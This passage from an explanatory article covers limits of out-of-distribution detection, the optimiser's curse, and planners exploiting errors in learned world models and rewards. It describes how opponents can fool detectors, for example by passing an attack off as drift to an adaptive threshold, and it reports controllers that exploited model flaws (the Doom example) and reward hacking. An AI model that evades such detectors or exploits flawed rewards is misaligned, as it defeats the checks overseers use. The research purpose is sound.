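| Linear rule on 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear rule on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The rule fitted to all the features had learned to recognise particular datasets, so its apparent gains shrank or disappeared when the out-of-distribution dataset was new. On ImageNet, the gain fell from almost 10 points to 2.5. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of almost 14 points became a loss of 6, so the developer would have done better not to fit anything.

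Lee and Kang explain this geometrically. Each OOD dataset is displaced from the familiar data in some direction in feature space. A linear rule fitted to that dataset points along its displacement, while a rule fitted to other datasets points along their average displacement, which lies at an angle θ to the new dataset's. Using the second rule multiplies the new dataset's separation from familiar data by cos θ. The average cosine was 0.418 for features that reveal which familiar class an input resembles, so more than half the separation was lost, and 0.910 for summaries that hide the class. Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's validation dataset, as many developers do, caused no loss.

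Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, meaning the detector usually ranked the "unfamiliar" documents as the more familiar ones. Those documents were memos, and the training data also contained memos. When memos were removed from the training data, the same method scored 0.911. In 19 tests without this error, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The network usually contained the information needed to tell the two apart, but detectors without labelled examples did not fully recover it.

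### What theory rules out

Theorists ask whether any detector could be guaranteed to work, given enough familiar data. In their setting, a learner sees only examples from the familiar distribution. In use, a share α of inputs comes from an OOD distribution instead, and the risk is the overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs flagged) + α × (share of OOD inputs missed)

The learner knows which pairs of familiar and OOD distributions are possible, but not which pair it faces.

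Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, some fixed number of examples is enough for every possible pair to bring the learner's risk within ε of the lowest achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can always reach this standard and stop, but the number of examples it needs depends on the pair, so nobody can state it in advance.

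*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves four impossibility theorems about the uniform kind. Two of them allow every pair of distributions, including pairs that overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of OOD images are blurred, and a share α of all inputs is OOD. Accepting blurred images causes an error rate of 0.5α, and flagging them causes 0.1(1 − α), so accepting is better only if fewer than one input in six is OOD. Familiar examples contain no information about α, so no number of them can settle which rule to use. Fang and colleagues prove that when every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable under risk for any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging.

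AUROC does not depend on α, but the second theorem shows that using it does not remove the problem. Different OOD distributions can overlap with the familiar one in different places and so require different rankings of the same inputs, and the learner cannot determine which ranking will be needed.

The other two theorems assume that familiar and OOD inputs never coincide, which removes the blurred images from the problem. Detection can still be unlearnable, under both risk and AUROC, if the set of available rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way, and it is normally finite for neural networks of fixed size. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough here. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection in this setting is learnable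 if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee has no practical value by itself.

They also prove positive results for narrower cases. For example, if there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable under risk exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal for both the familiar data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works in all cases.

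### What makes detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri examined which extra assumptions help. Every row below assumes that familiar and OOD inputs have disjoint supports, meaning that no input belongs to both.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ between the supports | Yes | Only if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
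| Familiar or OOD density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only if the familiar support has a known maximum size |
| Familiar support is convex (no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Familiar support is convex and the distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Disjoint supports don't guarantee that a system can learn to detect OOD inputs. Familiar inputs might fill the whole line from 0 to 1, or only the teeth of a very fine, irregular comb, with OOD inputs in the gaps. If the teeth are much finer than the spacing between the examples, both cases produce the same kind of data. A learner that accepts the whole line is right in the first case but misses every OOD input if the data came from the comb. A learner that accepts only tiny regions around its examples flags most familiar inputs if they fill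 the whole line. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the comb could always be finer. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every disjoint pair. If 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 9%, only slightly lower than the 10% risk from accepting everything.

A known gap τ rules out the fine comb. Everything within τ of a familiar example must be safe to accept, so the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each example and flag anything outside the balls without ever missing an OOD input. As examples accumulate, the balls cover more of the familiar data, and the learner can check on fresh examples whether they cover enough. If the familiar support could be of any size, no fixed number of balls is sure to be enough, which is why the guarantee is only non-uniform. If its maximum size is known, some fixed number is enough, but that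 number can be huge. For a region ten times as wide as τ, it is about 10 on a line and at least ten billion in ten dimensions. The networks in Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests have between 512 and 2,048 features.

A gradual change in density has a similar effect to a gap. If the density of familiar inputs must fall slowly to zero before OOD inputs can begin, few familiar inputs lie near the border, so the learner can reject everything outside the regions where familiar inputs are common.

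If the set of familiar inputs is convex, everything between familiar examples is also familiar, so the learner can accept the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. This works on a line but can fail on a disc. If nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on the disc's edge, the examples form the corners of a polygon, and almost every new input on the edge falls just outside it. Requiring the distribution to have a density excludes this case, because a density puts no probability on an infinitely thin edge. But a density can still concentrate probability in a very narrow band around the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all such distributions.

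The same paper extends the no-free-lunch theorem to detection. Detection is not uniformly learnable if there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which every division into familiar and OOD points is possible, as is every way of spreading the probability within each support. After n examples from a set of 2n points, at least half the points remain unseen, and each of these could be familiar or OOD. As with ordinary prediction, the theorem does not apply once some divisions are known to be impossible. But excluding most divisions may still not make detection learnable, because Garov and Chaudhuri also found an unlearnable case with a VC dimension of only 1.

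### Why benchmarks succeed anyway

These theorems require a learner to approach the best possible result on every allowed pair, including the worst. A benchmark tests only a handful of pairs, and these often have the helpful properties in the table. Photographs of textures and photographs of animals differ in many ways at once, so the gap between them may well be wide. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this as a plausible explanation, and also suggest that detectors may face average cases rather than the worst ones.

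However, the gap has to exist in the features that the detector uses, not just in the pictures. Cats and dogs look different to people, but the classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced almost the same features for both. Training on broad data probably helps because more of these differences are useful for the training task, so the network is more likely to keep them. A good benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a detector handles a new kind of OOD input, because the network may have preserved no gap between that input and familiar ones.

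### When an opponent chooses the input

An opponent doesn't have to leave a gap between unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones. The ball-based detector accepts anything within τ of a familiar example, so an opponent can search there for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. One successful input is enough, so the opponent doesn't have to spread inputs out gradually either. If a detector catches 99% of the OOD inputs that an opponent tries at random, finding one that passes takes about 100 attempts on average. The opponent can then reuse that input any number of times without changing the detector's AUROC.

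Any detector that reduces an input to a single number can also be fooled by unfamiliar inputs with normal scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a theorem of Zhang and colleagues that, unless the score almost completely identifies the input, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. In the worked example above, an image at (2, 1.75) has a score of 0.75²/0.25 = 2.25, the same as the image at (5, 1). An opponent could match the usual mixture of scores while always choosing images on one side of the car average, and monitoring the scores would not reveal this, however long it continued.

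This theorem does not show that the disguised inputs cause harm. A successful attack must both pass the detector and make the classifier fail, so no attack can succeed if the classifier is accurate on everything the detector accepts. In practice, attacks have often met both conditions. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* reported that even strong detectors were vulnerable to deliberately altered images.

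Some detectors adjust their threshold as conditions change, to limit false alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled inputs are not always enough to determine whether such an adjustment is safe. Suppose a detector normally flags the 5% of familiar inputs with the highest scores, and then 14.5% of inputs start to exceed its threshold. Familiar inputs may have drifted, or 10% of the inputs may now be OOD, with scores like those of the familiar inputs it normally flags. The two cases can produce identical data. Raising the threshold until the detector flags 5% again is right in the first case, but in the second the detector then misses about two thirds of the OOD inputs. An opponent could therefore pass off an attack as drift unless someone checks a sample of the flagged inputs by hand.

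## Why does an optimiser find the errors in its own model?

A system that plans with a learned model can meet misleading inputs without an opponent, because its own search finds them. The action it picks may have the best predicted result out of thousands because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the prediction alone doesn't show which.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

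*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value. Suppose three projects each have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent error that follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who always picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore get 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

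The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the analyst is then more likely to pick the best project. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulations, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time when the true values are 1 apart, and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. When the values are 3 apart, the analyst picks it 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

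Adding options makes the optimiser's curse worse, but only slowly. If all the true values are 0 and the errors are independent and standard normal, the highest estimate averages about 2.5 with 100 options and 3.9 with 10,000. The size of the errors matters more, since doubling it doubles the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value.

The curse is most harmful when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose an optimiser chooses among 1,000 familiar options with a true value of 1 and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true value of 0. All the estimates are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar options and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate is about 1.32 among the familiar options and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The optimiser picks an unfamiliar option more than 99.9% of the time and gets 0, whereas a random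 choice would give 0.91 on average. Even if there were only seven unfamiliar options, one of them would have the highest estimate about half the time.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves every estimate towards a typical value, and moves noisier estimates further. In this example, it would lower the highest estimate for an unfamiliar input from 2.5 to about 1.03, and the highest for a familiar input only from 1.32 to 1.28, so the optimiser would correctly choose the familiar one. But the correction requires knowing how noisy each estimate is. For a learned model, that means recognising unfamiliar inputs, which detectors often fail to do.

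### Inside a planning loop

A planner with a world model does not start with a fixed list of options. It generates them as it goes, and its search moves towards whatever the model rates highly. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, study a common method, the cross-entropy method. For a simulated task of pushing a block to a target position, it works as follows:

1. Observe the current state and draw 300 random sequences of actions.
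2. Run each sequence through the world model, using each predicted state to predict the next.
3. Give each sequence a cost, which is the distance between its predicted final state and the goal.
4. Keep the 10 cheapest sequences, draw new ones similar to them, and return to step 2.
5. After 30 rounds, carry out the average of the cheapest sequences.

If the model underestimates the cost of a movement that is rare in its training data, the sequences containing that movement survive step 4, and the next round has more of them.

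The braking model from the first section shows why the search tends to leave the range of the data. That model predicted a braking distance of 2v − 9.8 metres from test drives at 8 to 12 m/s, while the true distance was v²/10. Suppose fog limits the view to 50 metres, and the planner uses the model to find the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance. The model gives 29.9 m/s, but the car would need 89 metres to stop from that speed. The highest safe speed is 22.4 m/s. The planner leaves the range of the test drives only because it is searching for the highest speed, and it chooses one that is too high because the model underestimates the braking distance there.

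An error in the other direction would have been less dangerous. If the model had overestimated braking distances at high speed, the car would have driven more slowly than necessary. An optimiser seeks out options that its model overrates and avoids those that its model underrates. Underrating an option therefore leads to missed opportunities, and the error may never be discovered.

Planning several steps ahead adds another problem, because the model's predictions become its own inputs. Suppose each prediction adds an error of ε, and each step multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the error is

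ε × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

Errors compound much more in unstable situations than in stable ones. In an unstable situation with ε = 1 cm and L = 1.1, the error is 16 cm after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. If L is 1, the errors add up to 50 cm after 50 steps. If L is 0.9, as for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the total never exceeds 10 cm.

The formula assumes that ε stays the same, but it can grow if the predicted states drift away from the training data. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes of error in world models that generate video for training robots. The model builds on its own imperfect frames, and the robot's policy changes until its actions no longer resemble those in the data. In one example, the model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. On a standard measure of visual difference, frames from the paper's own model differed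 from the real ones by 0.047 over 128 frames and by 0.091 over 512. The error roughly doubled while the length quadrupled, so it did not grow exponentially here.

Looking too few steps ahead can limit a planner more than compounding error does. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that saw only the first real observation and then planned from its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and in 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead. Letting the five-step planner observe the real outcome after every step raised its success only to 30%. The five-step planner did worse because five steps were too few to judge progress towards a distant target.

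### Learning a game inside a model of it

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known demonstration of model exploitation. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

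Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use those numbers and the chosen action to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. Together these networks made a playable imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary search to look for a controller, a simple rule with 1,088 adjustable numbers, that survived as long as possible inside the imitation. Finally, they tested the controller in the real game.

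In early runs, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters in the imitation from ever firing. In some games it could also make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because it received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which gave it more to manipulate than a player sees on the screen.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. The ± figures show the spread of the scores.

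| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect inside the model and no better than random play in the real game. A higher temperature made the model more random, so its errors were harder to rely on, and at 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model. Too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from. Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so anyone choosing by them would have picked 0.10, which did worst in the real game.

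The result at a temperature of 0.10 is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. The monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so almost any controller would have got a perfect score without exploiting anything. The early runs are clearer evidence, because the controller had to move in a particular way to prevent the fireballs.

### Designs that score well and do not work

The same problem arises when engineers search for a better protein, molecule or material rather than a sequence of actions. Testing each candidate is expensive, so they fit a model to past test results and search for the design with the highest predicted score. Researchers call this offline model-based optimisation. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim and Gu, 2025) reviews its use in fields from protein engineering to materials discovery.

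*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a standard set of such tasks. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports results on seven of them. Each method produced 128 designs, and the table shows the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. Gradient ascent changes a design step by step in the direction that raises its predicted score fastest. CMA-ES is the evolutionary search that Ha and Schmidhuber used.

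| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.054 |
| DNA that binds a given protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 |
| DNA that attracts ribosomes | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.465 |
| Body of a four-legged robot ("Ant") | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 |
| Body of another robot ("D'Kitty") | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.724 |
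| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 0.604 |

On the protein task, all 128 of the evolutionary search's designs were nearly worthless, although the data contained a protein that scored 0.789. On the Ant task, gradient ascent reached about half the score of the best known body. But gradient ascent beat the best design in the data on five of the seven tasks, and the evolutionary search beat it on four. Neither method was consistently safer, so whether a search finds harmful errors depends on the optimiser as well as the task.

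Reporting the best of 128 designs also hides many failures, which matters to anyone who can build only a few. For the fluorescent protein, the ribosome task and the superconductor, the "true" score comes from another learned model, which may share some of the first model's errors.

Laboratory measurements avoid that weakness. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, redesigned the shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Their model predicted accurately on held-out data from the training distribution. They then ran 15 rounds of search from nine starting points for shells with high predicted scores, and made and tested about 5,000 designs, drawn from every stage of the search. The predicted scores rose from round to round, but the prediction error also rose sharply. Most designs from the later rounds could not form a working virus, although the model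 had predicted that all of them would. An accuracy test on held-out data could not have revealed this, because the search determined which designs the model had to score.

These failures are common but not inevitable. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that gradient ascent did well on short stretches of DNA that control gene activity, even though the model's predictions kept rising without a matching rise in the true scores. The paper suggests that something about this kind of data may be responsible, but does not establish the cause.

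Keeping the search close to the data would avoid most of the errors, but it would also miss most of the improvements. *Designs from data* (Kumar and Geng, 2021) explains when a search can find a design better than any in the data. Suppose a design's value is the sum of the values of its parts, and the data contain the best version of each part but never all of them together. If the model learns the value of each part, the optimiser can use it to find the best combination. The optimiser has to leave the data to find this design, and the search alone can't distinguish it from one that the model overrates.

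### Robot arms and half-open doors

Modern world models are much larger than the one Ha and Schmidhuber built, but optimisers still exploit them. Jia and colleagues tested models that predict what a camera will see after a robot acts. A planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final view is closest to it. With one of these models, DINO-WM, the planner fully succeeded on 45 of 112 short tasks in Metaworld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. In one failure, the model predicted that the planner's actions would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

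A planner can fail because it never tried a good plan or because it preferred a bad one. To find out which had happened, the researchers compared the model's predicted cost for a sequence of actions known to solve the task with its predicted costs for the plans the search had tried. In all 67 Metaworld failures, the search had tried at least one plan whose predicted cost was no higher than the known solution's. The known solutions had a real cost of 0, but the model predicted 0.58 for them and 0.32 for the plans the search preferred.

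The cost measure was sound when it used real outcomes, giving a random successful plan a lower cost than a random failed one 94% of the time. With predicted outcomes, this fell to 54%, close to guessing. When the two plans were for the same task, the successful one had the lower predicted cost only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The optimiser's curse would explain this, since many of the failed plans were there only because the search had picked them for their low predicted cost.

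A bigger search should help if the improvements it finds are real. Making the search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but full successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, they rose from 27 to 34, which chance could explain. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports one case from a block-pushing task in which four rounds of improvement produced a plan that had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded. Eight rounds lowered the predicted cost to 10.3, but the robot failed. Only one of the study's eight scenes showed any such change, so it doesn't establish how often extra planning does harm.

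Other planners fail because the search misses a solution that the model would have rated correctly. In 29 of 34 failures on the block-pushing task in Jia and colleagues' study, the model rated the known solution above everything the search had tried. Making the search four times larger raised successes on that task from 62 to 70 out of 96.

To check that the model's errors caused the exploitation, the researchers stored the DINO-WM predictor's numbers less precisely, keeping the block-pushing tasks and the planner the same. At full precision, the model rated a failing plan above the known solution in 22% of failures. This share rose to 80% with 6 bits per number and 91% with 4 bits. For the second model, it was 33% at full precision (only two of six failures), zero at 6 bits and 73% at 4 bits. This is good evidence that exploitation depends on the size of a model's errors and is not a fixed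 property of planning.

Training inside an imperfect model can still improve a policy. Jiang and colleagues trained a robot policy inside their video model, with several precautions against exploiting the model's errors, and its average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly in the task environment with the same number of trials reached only 44.6%.

### Adversarial examples and wrong rewards

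Model exploitation resembles the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker and a designer may both use gradient ascent on a learned function, but the attacker wants an error, while the designer gets one by accident when looking for a good design. Adversarial examples usually lie close to ordinary data, so developers try to make the model's answers change less under small alterations. Trabucco and colleagues point out that this may not help in design, where a small alteration can change a design's true value.

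The other problem is a wrongly specified reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines both problems as errors in ranking policies. A world model, which predicts what will happen, is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Reward hacking is possible if the stated reward, which defines what is worth having, ranks two policies in the opposite order from the reward the designer really wants.

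*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which a faulty model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. The reward for reaching the goal quickly is correct, but the model is wrong because the wall is solid. Asking people which of two imagined routes does the task better could make matters worse, because they may prefer the shorter one. Asking which route is more realistic would expose the error.

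Carrying out the plan also helps to tell the two problems apart. An agent that exploits its model walks into the wall and gets less reward than it predicted, while an agent with a wrong reward can get exactly the reward it predicted and still leave the designer unhappy with the result. In offline design the terms overlap, and Kim and Gu use "reward hacking" for designs that exploit errors in a learned score. If the score is meant to predict something measurable, such as a protein's brightness, making the protein and measuring it will reveal the error, but won't show whether brightness was the right thing to ask for.

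## Can an imperfect model be safe to plan with?

A search tends to pick out its model's errors, and making the model more accurate may not be enough to prevent harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, proves that almost no imperfect model is accurate enough to be safe under a strict standard. Under a looser standard, an imperfect model is safe for planning a limited number of steps ahead, and the paper gives a formula for that number.

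### States, transitions and value

The paper describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks one of a finite number of actions and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The real environment and the world model each have their own table of these transition probabilities, but they share the same rewards.

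A policy's value is its expected total reward, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This sum is the planning horizon, h, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

Suppose a delivery van earns 1 on each day that it starts in working order, and nothing after it breaks down for good. Each day it can take a valley road, which is safe, or a hill road, which has a 1% chance of wrecking it. If future earnings are discounted by 1% a day, giving an effective horizon of 100 days, always taking the valley road is worth 100 and always taking the hill road is worth about 50. Now suppose the world model swaps the risks of the two roads. None of its probabilities is off by more than one percentage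 point, but a planner that uses it will take the hill road every day and earn about half of what it predicted.

### When two models disagree about policies

The van's model is exploitable in the sense given earlier, because it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their ranking in the real environment. The formal definition applies to any two transition models and requires only one pair of policies, A and B, where A has the higher value under one model and B has the higher value under the other.

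A larger error can be harmless. If the model ranked the roads correctly but put the hill road's risk at 5%, it would value the hill road at 17 instead of 50. Any fixed rule that uses the valley road more often would still rank above one that uses it less, both in the model and in reality. The paper calls two models equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, and calls a model trivial if every policy has the same value under it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse a ranking, and that the largest possible error can leave every policy's value exactly right.

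The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy reachable by slightly changing that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable.

### Why a reversal almost always exists

A policy is a list of probabilities. A world model can be right about whether raising each probability helps and still rank two policies in the wrong order, because it has the trade-off between the probabilities wrong. For example, raising one probability might add 2 per unit to the policy's real value and raising another might add 1, while the model reverses these rates. Raising the first by 0.03 and lowering the second by 0.04 then increases the real value by 0.02 but lowers the predicted value by 0.05, so the model prefers the old policy even though the new one is better.

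The list of these rates is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises value fastest. If the real and predicted gradients point in different directions, as they do here, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. Avoiding a reversal requires the two gradients to point the same way at every policy in the set.

The harder part of the proof shows that models whose gradients always line up must be equivalent. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that line up throughout a small region line up everywhere. Any two policies with the same real value are connected by a smooth path along which the real value stays constant. Because the gradients line up, the predicted value also stays constant along that path. The predicted value therefore depends only on the real value, and it rises whenever the real value rises, so the two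 rankings are the same.

The theorem still applies when the planner is restricted to good policies, because the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best one contains an open set. The set of policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state also contains an open set.

The dials also show that even a slight disagreement about one trade-off makes two models exploitable, because a large set of policies always contains pairs whose real values are almost equal.

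### The same question about rewards

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. A reward for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between any two of the eight possible combinations.

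That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, then earns an average reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0. The owner ranks them the other way, valuing them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable in this way. Their proof uses the fact that value is a weighted sum of rewards. Value depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way, because the probabilities at each step multiply those of earlier steps, so the 2026 paper needed the gradient argument. That argument doesn't depend on why two values differ, so it proves both theorems.

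A wrong model and a wrong reward are still not interchangeable problems. Whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would also reverse it in the real environment, but a wrong reward can cause reversals that no wrong model can. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 each time it presses a red button. Mistakenly rewarding it for pressing a blue button instead would reverse the ranking of "always red" and "always blue". A wrong model of what happens after a press could not, because the reward depends only on which button the machine presses.

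The results also differ for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for almost any finite set, some non-trivial reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as equal. Their proof needs a minor condition, which the 2026 paper adds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee, and concludes that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets". Its counterexample doesn't support that wording. The set has three policies: one always earns the reward, one earns it in only one of two states, and one never earns it. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, so no model gives a different ranking, whether safe or exploitable.

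A planner that chooses from a short list of policies can be safe even with an imperfect model. If the policies' real values are at least 2 apart and the model's error on each value is below 1, the model ranks them all correctly. Accuracy alone can't guarantee a correct ranking on an open set of policies, because the gaps between real values there can be arbitrarily small.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

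Tiny reversals rarely matter, so the paper also gives a looser definition that ignores them. Two models are ε-exploitable if, for some policies A and B, one model assigns A a value more than ε above B's and the other does the reverse. Ruling this out requires a limit on the error in a policy's predicted value.

Researchers call such a limit a simulation lemma, after one that Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved. For each state and action, take the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let δ be the largest such share. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the standard form of the lemma is

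value error ≤ h(h − 1)δ

The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon leaves more time for a mistake to happen and more reward for it to affect.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this formula overcounts. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. But the model can only misplace probability that is still in the right place. After t steps the two models still agree on at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of it, which for δ = 0.01 is 37% after 100 steps. Their corrected version is

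value error ≤ h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100, this lowers the limit from 99 to 49.75. No formula in h and δ alone can give a lower limit, because the van's model is wrong by exactly this amount. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any further improvement must come from how developers train the model.

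The safe horizon follows quickly. Suppose the real environment puts A more than ε above B and the model puts B more than ε above A. Then the model's errors on A and B add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If no value error can exceed ε, no such reversal exists. Setting the corrected limit equal to ε and solving for h gives

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Up to this horizon, no two policies of any kind are reversed by more than ε. When ε is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

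| Worst transition error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.25 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps |

A car that makes ten decisions a second could plan about one second ahead with δ = 0.01 and ten seconds ahead with δ = 0.0001. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold, partly because ε stays fixed while the total possible reward grows with the horizon. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the car can plan 12 steps ahead with δ = 0.01 and 1,112 with δ = 0.0001.

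Experiments fit the general pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes tests in which planners did best with a horizon shorter than the true one, and the best horizon grew as the model learned from more data.

The simulation lemma also limits how much a planner can lose. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the value error, because the model can overestimate the first policy's value and underestimate the second's by up to that error each. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the planner loses at most 2 out of a possible 11, so an exploitable model can still be good enough to plan with.

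### One badly modelled region

Since δ is the worst error over all states and actions, a single unfamiliar situation can ruin the guarantee. A car's world model might be nearly perfect on dry, wet and snowy roads but have no data on flooded ones. If it is completely wrong about one action in one flooded state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or 2 steps when ε is 1. The horizon is just as short for a trip through a desert, where the car is unlikely to meet a flood.

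The car can still work in the desert even if its model is wrong about floods. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) gives an exact formula for the value error, which is the horizon h times the average one-step error over the states and actions that the policy meets in reality. Floods therefore add no error for a policy that never meets one. If floods make up one step in 1,000 and the model is right about everything else, the value error at a horizon of 11 is at most 0.11, however wrong the model is about floods.

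A planner chooses where to go, so if the model overrates flooded roads, perhaps because they are empty, the planner will send the car there more often. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second simulation lemma that accounts for this. It measures the model's error on the training data instead of at the worst point, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The lemma therefore gives little assurance about a planner that behaves very differently from that policy, even if the model fits the data perfectly.

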